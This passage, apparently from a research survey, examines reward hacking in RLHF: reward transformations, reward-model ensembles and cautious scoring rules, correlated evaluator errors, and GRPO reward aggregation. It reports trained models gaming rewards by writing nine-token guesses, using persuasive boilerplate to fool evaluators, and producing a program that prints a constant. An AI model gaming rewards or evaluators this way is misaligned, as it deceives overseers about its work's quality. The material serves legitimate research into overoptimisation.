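| Sigmoid (p itself) | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented the near-total failure that followed training on the raw reward. But the model's reward kept rising while its win rate fell, and it ended up slightly worse than it started. The reward model's accuracy may explain why a tighter limit helped. It predicted fairly reliably which response the judge would prefer up to a predicted preference of about 80%, which corresponds to a reward only 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, higher rewards were a poor guide to quality.

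Diminishing returns cannot fully explain the improvement, because rescaling by the minimum and maximum did almost as well without them. That method only shrinks the rewards. Dividing every reward by 20 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 20, and Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from weaker optimisation. The sigmoid's advantage became clearer in a second pass through the data, when its win rate held up while the rescaled reward's win rate declined.

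Clipping probably failed because its upper limit was tied to the running average and rose with the scores. A low fixed limit did help. The position of the reference mattered again, since a sigmoid with no reference performed much worse. The log-sigmoid in this comparison used a higher reference than the sigmoid and is twice as steep at the reference, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm.

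At β = 0.005, neither curve would protect a model trained to the optimum. Training could raise an exploit's probability relative to that of a response at the reference by a factor of up to 2^200 under the log-sigmoid and e^100 under the sigmoid. The sigmoid model stayed good because training ended long before the optimum. Fu and colleagues similarly describe the main benefit as a longer period in which a developer can stop training and still have a good model. The transformation did little to improve the best model reached during training.

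They tested only one reward at a time, and the sigmoid would be a poor way to combine several. It flattens at the bottom as well as the top, so a perfect score on one reward and complete failure on another add up to 1, the same total as matching the reference on both. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* lists their method as a remedy for flawed reward models and treats the hacking caused by adding valid rewards as a separate problem.

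The results also depended on the model and the training algorithm. With PPO, training on raw rewards eventually ruined Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the sigmoid kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained hacking with either reward. With GRPO, the sigmoid only reduced the damage to Llama, whose win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw rewards and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen's final win rate was slightly higher with the raw reward (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

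Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards and that GRPO doesn't have. Very large rewards make the critic unstable. GRPO may also undo part of the transformation. It compares several responses to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If the curve compresses five high rewards to within a thousandth of a point of one another, dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again, and the model still has a strong incentive to produce the highest-scoring response.

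## Ensembles of reward models and conservative scoring

Suppose three reward models give the same response scores of 8, 8 and 2. If they measure helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, all three scores can be right, because the response may just be too long. But at least one score is wrong if the models form a reward-model ensemble and all measure helpfulness on the same scale. Developers use ensembles in the hope that an exploit that works on one model will not work on the rest. Premise 3, that each channel needs a separate exploit, rests on the same assumption.

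The difference affects how cautious a combining rule should be. When channels measure different qualities, extra weight on the lowest score reflects how much people mind a failure on that quality. A polite refusal of a dangerous request deserves a low score for helpfulness, so a rule that used only the lowest score would mark it down even though no model had made a mistake. In an ensemble, all the members estimate the same true score, and extra weight on the lowest estimate guards against overestimates. Overestimates matter more than underestimates because the optimiser searches for high scores and so disproportionately finds overrated responses. The drawback is that one member can lower a good response's combined score by underrating it.

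### Three rules for the same ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

- the mean
- the minimum, which is the lowest score
- a variance rule, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, so that disagreement lowers the total

Suppose all five members of an ensemble score an honest response 0, and an exploit raises one member's score to x. Under the mean, the total is 0.2x, which keeps rising with x. Under the minimum, the total stays at 0. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, the total is 0.2x − 0.08x², which peaks at x = 1.25 and is negative above 2.5. Exploiting a single member is therefore locally self-limiting under the variance rule. But if the exploit raises all five scores to x, the variance is zero and the total is x under every rule.

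Like the Mazziotta–Pareto index, the variance rule can lower the total when one score rises. If only one member of the ensemble gives an unusually good answer a high score, that score can lower the answer's total.

Comparing members' scores also requires a common zero point, which human comparisons don't supply. If one member scored every response to a prompt two points lower than the others, the minimum would always be that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by training each reward model with a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison to add up to roughly zero.

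### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one expression, which they call the effective reward:

effective reward = −β · ln(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is taken over the members' scores r for one response. The formula can be derived by supposing that an adversary reweights the members to make the response look as bad as possible, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The adversary's best choice is to weight each member in proportion to exp(−r/β), and the effective reward is the resulting weighted average score plus the penalty.

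When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the weights, so the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the effective reward equals exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the theory also gives a value for λ.

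Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. If the eight give it 1 and the two give it 0, the mean is 0.8, the minimum is 0 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
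| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | nearly 100% | 0.03 | −3.20 |

At β = 0.02, the variance rule scores the response at −3.2, although no member scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but they still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles because the full formula is very sensitive to a single low score when β is small. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. With five, the estimate's typical error is about 71%.

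The effective reward is a concave aggregation rule built in the same way as the power means. Adding 10 to every member's score adds 10 to the effective reward and leaves the trade-offs between members unchanged. This avoids a problem with the geometric mean, where the same shift can change those trade-offs.

The same property makes the ensemble vulnerable to an exploit that works on every member. If every member's score rises by one point, the effective reward rises by one point, however high the scores already are. The effective reward has diminishing returns only when some members' scores rise more than others'. The log-sigmoid transformation, by contrast, flattens any high score, whether or not other reward models also give a high score. A developer could use both by applying the log-sigmoid to the ensemble's effective reward.

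Uncertainty alone does not require caution either. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β · ln(average of exp(r/β)), from Bayesian inference. At β = 0.1, the suspect response scores 0.98 under this formula and 0.16 under the cautious one. The case for caution is that optimisation will favour responses that the ensemble's members overrate.

In both formulas, β is also the KL weight used in training. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both purposes for simplicity, but say the values could differ. A useful consequence is that the scoring becomes more cautious as optimisation becomes stronger. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether this helps.

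### Experiments with cautious rules

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a cheaper substitute for human judgments of true quality. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models and later scored the results. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

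In one set of tests, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters produced up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one with the highest combined score. All the ensemble rules raised the final gold score above the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, the gold score eventually declined with the mean rule as the number of responses grew, but not with the minimum or variance rule.

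Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance rule reduced the late fall in gold score, but prevented it completely only with a small KL weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. The cautious rules therefore let the model move further from its starting point before the scores became misleading.

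The researchers also tracked how much the members disagreed. When they trained on the mean with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times, compared with an increase of about 20% under the variance rule. The optimiser was evidently finding responses that some members overrated, and penalising disagreement stopped most of this. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little.

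These are the best results for cautious scoring, but the set-up favours it. Random mislabelling doesn't teach every member of the ensemble to reward the same thing, but people's mistakes are often systematic. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, for example, every reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length.

### Exploits that fooled every member

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks. They used human comparisons for two of them, giving helpful replies in conversation and summarising Reddit posts. For the third, writing news summaries consistent with the source, they used existing data on whether one text follows from another. To find out where ensemble members' shared mistakes came from, they pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then turned each copy into a reward model five times, producing 25 reward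 models for every task and size.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed when choosing the best of many responses. For helpfulness and Reddit summaries, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so models that differed only in their later training still shared many mistakes.

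The researchers therefore compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. When the largest of these reward models picked the best Reddit summary, a still larger reward model judged it against a summary from the starting model.

| Reward used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five members from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five members from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

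Varying the pretraining removed about a third of the cases in which a single reward model failed to improve on the starting model, while varying only the later training removed about a seventh. The rule for combining scores mattered much less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. More cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly in small or correlated ensembles because it uses only one score.

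Reinforcement learning still exploited the ensembles. The judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. The judge had learned from the same data as the ensemble, and a separate language model that had not seen that data detected more of this gaming.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that every member rewarded:

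- In conversation, the share of replies formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparison data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Varying the pretraining did not prevent any of these. The researchers suggest that ensembles are good at detecting borderline cases but not responses far from the training data. If every member has learned that somewhat longer summaries are slightly better, they may all extend that pattern to summaries twice the normal length. They then all give these summaries high scores, and a rule that penalises disagreement does not lower them.

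### How much a small shared error matters

A calculation shows how quickly shared errors remove an ensemble's advantage. Suppose a reward model's errors average zero, but for large t, the chance that it overrates a response by more than t points is 1/t². It then overrates 1% of responses by more than 10 points.

The mean of four independent models is more than 10 points too high when their errors add up to more than 40. With errors like these, that usually happens because one model makes a very large error. Each model overrates one response in 1,600 by more than 40 points, so the mean is more than 10 points too high for about four in 1,600, or 0.25%. The minimum is more than 10 points too high only when all four models are, which happens once in 100 million responses.

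Now suppose a tenth of each model's large errors come from a source that all four share. Each figure in the table is the chance that the combined score is more than 10 points too high.

| Errors | One model | Mean of four | Minimum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | about 0.25% | 0.000001% |
| One tenth shared | 1% | about 0.33% | about 0.1% |
| All shared | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the reward models' errors are independent, taking the minimum of their scores fails about 250,000 times less often than taking the mean. That advantage falls to about three times when the models share a tenth of their large errors. Using a hundred models would hardly help, because the minimum would still fail on 0.1% of responses and the mean on 0.11%.

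An optimiser that searches widely will find failures this common. In a search of 12,500 responses, the size of the largest in Coste and colleagues' experiments, four independent models would almost never all overrate the same response by more than 10 points. If a tenth of their large errors were shared, all four would overrate about 12 responses by that much. Premise 3 therefore needs a very strong form of independence, because even if most exploits work on only one model, the optimiser can search for the few that work on all of them.

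### How often evaluators are wrong together

The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from language models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences on whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one pair.

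The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli trained them on the correct answers.

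All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, but 9% of those answers were still wrong. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, so the judges may do better on clearer questions.

Correlation between pairs of judges can also understate the danger. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. They are never all wrong together if the third errs exactly when the other two split, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if it errs exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong. A developer who checked only pairs of judges would see no difference between these ensembles, though taking the minimum score would be far safer in the first.

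Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. The models were answering problems rather than scoring responses, and the figure comes from only 17 problems. Still, it shows that models from different companies can fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest.

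A developer cannot detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every reward model in the ensemble overrates a response by three points, the scores look the same as if the response were three points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that finding such errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about how its members err. They add that one stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for the truth, because its own mistakes look like errors that all the members share.

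They also tested different combining rules on grade-school mathematics. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and they chose one answer per problem by combining the scores of five judges. Using the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and using the minimum or the variance rule gave one for 10.8%, a difference too small to mean much with so few problems. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer for about 37%. Averaged over all the judges, a panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did, and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. As in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, using several judges helped, but the rule for combining their scores made little difference.

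### Larger ensembles against stronger optimisation

Even without extreme errors, a wider search can cancel the benefit of an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how much the combined score overstates the quality of the chosen response, on average. Apart from any constant bias, the limit is

√(2v · ln K)

where K is the number of responses searched and v measures the spread of the combined error. If each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging more and more judges brings v down from 1 to 0.5 but no further. At K = 100, a single judge has a limit of about 3.0. An unlimited ensemble of these judges has the same limit at K = 10,000. The limit grows slowly, but it has no ceiling unless v is zero.

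*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model trained to the optimum on the mean of n reward models, each drawn independently from the same training process, with all rewards bounded. If that process gives every response the right score on average, the trained model's true quality approaches what training on the true reward would achieve as n grows. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves the upper bound on it.

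If the process is biased, adding reward models brings the trained model closer to the one that the biased average reward would produce. A thousand reward models that all overrate lists would teach the model to write lists more consistently than a single reward model would. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the habits Eisenstein and colleagues found.

The guarantee also weakens as β falls, because the exponential in the formula for the best policy magnifies errors as well as real differences in quality. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Averaging 100 independent reward models reduces a typical one-point error to 0.1, and the factor to 2.7. But at β = 0.01, even that 0.1-point error multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Keeping the factor constant when β falls tenfold takes a hundred times as many reward models, all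 with independent errors. An unbiased ensemble can therefore limit gaming at any given β if it is large enough, but the size required grows without limit as β approaches zero.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training the model against every plausible reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one, which covers more rewards than anyone could train as separate reward models. In principle, this can protect against an exploit that works on every trained reward model, as long as some reward in the set penalises it. But someone has to choose the required correlation. Setting it too high could exclude the reward that would have penalised the exploit, while setting it too low could make the model too cautious to improve.

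### Merging reward models into one

Running several reward models on every response takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for versions that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scoring layers to one shared network and found that this also reduced overoptimisation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) went further and averaged the weights of several reward models into one. This works only if the models come from the same pretraining run, so it gives up the variety in pretraining that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

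Averaging the weights of several reward models into one merged model reduces the influence of rare features more than averaging the models' scores does. In a simplified model that Ramé and colleagues analyse, a feature that a fraction p of training runs learn has an influence of p on the average score, but p² in the merged model. The influence of a quirk learned by one run in five drops from 0.2 to 0.04, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full influence. Merging therefore suppresses individual quirks, such as memorised labelling mistakes, but does not reduce shared biases. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the merged one probably will too.

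In summarisation experiments, a language model trained with six merged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Merging ten delayed the collapse in quality but did not prevent it, and the best result was no higher than with six. Merging two reward models also worked better than averaging their scores, but the researchers did not test larger ensembles that average scores because of the cost.

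Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, train a reward model with several specialised parts and then merge them. With a small language model, training on their reward generally led to higher gold scores than training on the mean, the minimum, the variance rule or the weight average of Ramé and colleagues. The gold score still fell after its peak. Their gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so the test could miss biases that both learned from those comparisons.

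### A panel of evaluators with a few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a more varied panel. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when they rewarded correct answers directly.

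But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to persuade the evaluator with formulaic solutions, repeating the final answer or asserting that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then used a panel of four evaluators, made up of the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the four probabilities. This reward has diminishing returns and falls sharply if even one evaluator gives a low probability. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. The reward also has a ceiling, since no probability can exceed 100%.

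The reward rose more smoothly with the panel, but accuracy collapsed just as before. The model had found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. A concave rule, a ceiling on the reward and evaluators from several developers did not stop the gaming in this case, though the evaluators were all small and larger ones might be harder to game.

Showing the evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems did work. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%. The model being trained had no way to distinguish these problems from the rest, so trying to persuade the evaluator was risky on all of them.

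The logarithm may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose an exploit raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99% on an ordinary problem but lowers it from 95% to 0.1% when the evaluator can see the correct answer. If the evaluator sees the answer for 1% of problems, the exploit gains an average of about 0.04 per problem from the ordinary ones and loses about 0.07 from the others. If the reward were the probability itself, the exploit would gain 0.04 and lose only 0.01. Steep penalties for low scores can therefore make a small amount of reliable evidence much more effective. For qualities such as helpfulness, which have no answer key, people would have to provide that evidence by carefully judging a sample of the responses.

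## Experiments where the combined reward rose and the task suffered

The ensembles failed because their members overrated some responses. Training can also go wrong even when every reward is accurate, as in the arithmetic example where a model trained for correctness and brevity learned to guess. Two groups of researchers studied this failure in 2026, and in both sets of experiments the total reward rose while the model got worse at its task.

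### How GRPO compares responses

Both groups mainly used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. For each response in a group answering the same prompt, it calculates an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses are correct and a correct response earns 1, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

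Because GRPO only compares responses within a group, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by ten doesn't affect training. A group whose responses all earn the same reward provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026) estimate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this happens to 44% of groups of eight responses on a large set of math problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

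*Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that the same cancellation removes a secondary reward from the advantage once that reward becomes constant, leaving only the main reward. A saturated reward should then stop affecting training, even when the rewards are simply added together.

### One easy reward and one hard one

Li and colleagues give a general version of their guessing model, with a pass/fail main reward, such as correctness, and a pass/fail secondary reward, such as brevity. The language model can take a shortcut, such as a bare guess, make a real attempt, or do nothing useful. A shortcut and a real attempt each earn both rewards with probability η, which they call the compatibility of the two rewards. Otherwise, the shortcut earns only the secondary reward, while the attempt earns only the main reward with probability ρ, or nothing. Doing nothing useful earns neither reward.

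An aggregation rule is symmetric if swapping the two channels never changes the total. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up always choosing the shortcut under any symmetric rule that rewards passing one channel and never pays less for passing both. This holds whatever the model did before training, provided η and ρ are below 1. When a response doesn't pass both channels, the shortcut still passes one, while the attempt sometimes passes neither. The shortcut's lead in expected reward is therefore

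(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · (f₁ − f₀)

where f₁ is the total for passing one channel and f₀ the total for passing none.

If ρ is 0.9 and η is 0.1, an attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut is correct 10% of the time. If people value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, an attempt is worth 0.83 to them and the shortcut is worth 0.19. Yet the shortcut's average reward is 0.045 higher.

The theorem describes average updates over unlimited training, and the shortcut can take over slowly. In a simulation of this case, the model initially attempted the task 45% of the time and took the shortcut 5% of the time. Attempts became more frequent at first, so a developer who stopped training early would have had a good model. The model took the shortcut 99% of the time only after about 10,000 updates.

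### What a curve does to pass/fail rewards

Diminishing returns on each channel make no difference here. A pass/fail channel r has only two possible scores, and a straight line fits any two points. Whatever finite curve φ the designer applies, the transformed score is

φ(r) = φ(0) + (φ(1) − φ(0)) · r

The sum of the transformed channels is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the original channels. If every channel gets the same increasing curve, the weights are equal, and GRPO cancels the constant and the common scale.

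The log-sigmoid transformation acts like a logical AND on graded rewards, but not on pass/fail rewards. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a pass scores −0.13 and a fail −2.13. Two fails, one of each, and two passes then total about −4.25, −2.25 and −0.25, which are evenly spaced, just like the plain pass counts of 0, 1 and 2. In their brevity experiment, the log-sigmoid models answered correctly 12.5% and 20.0% of the time, compared with 11.9% and 20.7% for models trained on the plain average.

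A steeper curve near zero doesn't help either. If the designer uses the logarithm of r + 0.0001, a fail scores −9.2, but a response that passes one channel still scores exactly halfway between one that passes neither and one that passes both. Without the added constant, a fail would score minus infinity, and GRPO could not compute a group mean.

Applying a curve to the total can matter because the total has three possible values. The table uses the same example, with the reward for passing both channels set to 1.

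| Rule | Average reward for the shortcut | Average reward for an attempt | Shortcut's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the average | 0.736 | 0.673 | 0.064 |
| Average | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.045 |
| Square of the average | 0.325 | 0.3025 | 0.0225 |
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Secondary credit only for correct answers | 0.100 | 0.505 | −0.405 |

Diminishing returns on the total make the problem worse. Taking the square root raises the reward for passing one channel from 0.5 to 0.71, so a response that passes only one channel loses less. Increasing returns shrink the shortcut's lead but cannot reverse it. Using the minimum produces a tie, and so does the geometric mean, which equals the minimum when scores are pass/fail. By the reasoning Li and colleagues use for other ties, training settles on whichever action the model chose more often at the start.

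The last row is their remedy, trust-anchored gating. With P for the main reward and A for the secondary one, the total is

P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. Li and colleagues prove that training under this rule converges on real attempts for any positive λ, as long as attempts sometimes succeed. The rule works because it treats the channels differently, and it has no diminishing returns.

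### Correct and brief

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. Most runs had no KL penalty. Responses under 200 tokens earned the brevity reward. The table shows the average response length in tokens and pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems that a model solved at least once in four tries.

| Reward used in training | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: length | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: length |
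|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Average | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Brevity credit only for correct answers | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

Training on the average or the minimum produced models that wrote nine-token guesses. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 did not prevent this, and with β = 1 the models learned almost nothing. By guessing, the 4B model solved more problems than it had solved before training, probably because its earlier responses often hit the 512-token limit before reaching an answer. A model trained on correctness alone is therefore a fairer comparison than the untrained model.

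The failure of the minimum is harder to explain, because it rewards exactly what the designer asked for, a response that is both correct and short. After training on the minimum, 20.5% of the 4B model's responses were correct and short, compared with 33.2% after training with gating. The minimum therefore did worse than gating even by its own measure, so its model got stuck more than it gamed the score. Before training, only 0.3% of its responses were correct and short. Guessing raises that figure quickly, but a model that only guesses no longer writes the full solutions it could have learned to shorten.

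Suppose such a model produces six wrong guesses, one lucky guess and one correct solution that is too long. The average gives the long solution 0.5, the same as a wrong guess, and gives the lucky guess 1. The minimum gives the long solution and the wrong guesses 0, and the lucky guess 1. After GRPO standardises the scores, the long solution has an advantage of −0.38 under both rules, so training makes full solutions even rarer. Gating with λ = 1 gives the long solution an advantage of 0.90. The result in *Goldilocks RL* offers little protection for the same reason, because the brevity reward cancels only while every response is short and counts against a full solution as soon as one appears.

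Satiation failed for a similar reason. Li and colleagues adapted the constraints of Moskovitz and colleagues so that the weight on brevity fell once more than half the responses were short. The weight reached zero within about twenty steps, after which only correctness was rewarded. But pass@4 still ended at 0.140 and 0.222, presumably because the models had already stopped writing solutions that training could reinforce.

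Gating kept most of the accuracy and shortened responses by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone. It did not eliminate guessing, since 39% of the 1.7B model's responses were short and wrong. Accuracy fell further on two Llama models with a limit of 128 tokens, which answered 66% and 63% of problems correctly with gating, compared with 77% when trained on correctness alone. Several symmetric rules did only slightly worse than gating on the Llama models, because the models learned to reason within the limit.

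### Secondary rewards that conflict with the task

Li and colleagues also simulated a faulty grader that gives credit for any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. The table shows pass@4 after training.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Average | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% negative answers | 0.040 | 0.616 |
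| Minimum | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Credit for negative answers only if correct | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Models trained on the average gave negative answers at least 99.9% of the time. The small weight protected only the larger model, and the minimum protected only the smaller one. Under the minimum, a response can earn reward only on the 5% of problems where a negative answer is correct, so the model learns only from those.

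Using a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did not prevent the problem. When Li and colleagues trained it on the average, its accuracy for most of the run stayed close to that of a copy trained on correctness alone, but then fell to 4%, so a short trial would have missed the drop.

The same failures appeared in programming. The main reward required a program to pass every test, and the secondary one required it to run in under 60 milliseconds. Training on the average of the two gave pass@4 of 0.096 for the 1.7B model and 0.350 for the 4B model, both below the untrained models' scores. One program printed a constant without reading its input. Training on correctness alone gave 0.325 and 0.593. With gating, pass@4 was 0.355 and 0.595, and the programs ran 11% to 15% faster than those from training on correctness alone.

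When Li and colleagues lowered the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, averaging reduced pass@4 to 0.000 and 0.108, while gating kept it at 0.335 and 0.585. With only 185 held-out problems, small differences mean little, but the drops under averaging are far too large to be chance.

### Why a small weight may not protect the main reward

If correctness matters most, the obvious remedy is to give brevity a small weight. In the two-channel model with η = 0, an attempt has the higher expected reward whenever the ratio of the secondary weight to the main weight is less than ρ. A weighted sum can therefore be enough, as one would expect from Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, but the right weights depend on how often the model succeeds, which varies from prompt to prompt.

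GRPO makes this harder because, on difficult prompts, it cancels the effect of giving a reward a small weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and that none of eight responses is correct but two are short. The short responses get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.025, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.043, so the short responses get an advantage of 1.73. Correct responses would get the same advantage if two of the eight were correct, and so would short responses if brevity had a weight of 0.001. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and in those groups the model can learn only brevity.

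In simulations with incompatible rewards, Li and colleagues found that any secondary weight smaller than the main one was safe when attempts succeeded at least 75% of the time. When attempts succeeded 20% of the time or less, even a secondary weight one-thousandth of the main one led to the shortcut. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with weights from 10% to 50% on the negative-answer reward. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers.

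Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), omits the division by the standard deviation, so a small weight stays small. It still collapsed when Li and colleagues gave both rewards equal weight. They did not test it on language models with a small weight on the secondary reward, where it should help most.

### Standardising each reward separately

When rewards are added together, those that vary more have more influence on the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a formula in *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives the GRPO advantage a correlation of 0.98 with the more variable reward and 0.20 with the other. To correct this, the paper standardises each reward within the group before adding them.

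One experiment tested translation into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training a small Llama model with ordinary GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but in one example it wrote simple English with no Japanese characters. A separate language model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. Standardising each reward separately raised this to 69%.

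*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately for a different reason. If one of two responses passes nothing, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one reward or two. Standardising each reward before adding them gives that response twice as much advantage for passing both as for passing one.

They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, its accuracy was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after ordinary GRPO and 29.4% after training with their method. The share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and to 6.5% with their method.

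Yet training with separate standardisation collapsed in Li and colleagues' experiments. With the 200-token limit, pass@4 ended at 0.151 and 0.217. The difference may be due to how compatible the rewards were, since many real solutions fit into 4,000 tokens but few fit into 200. In the two-channel model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, separate standardisation leads to the shortcut when compatibility is below 0.18. Above that, the result depends on the starting point.

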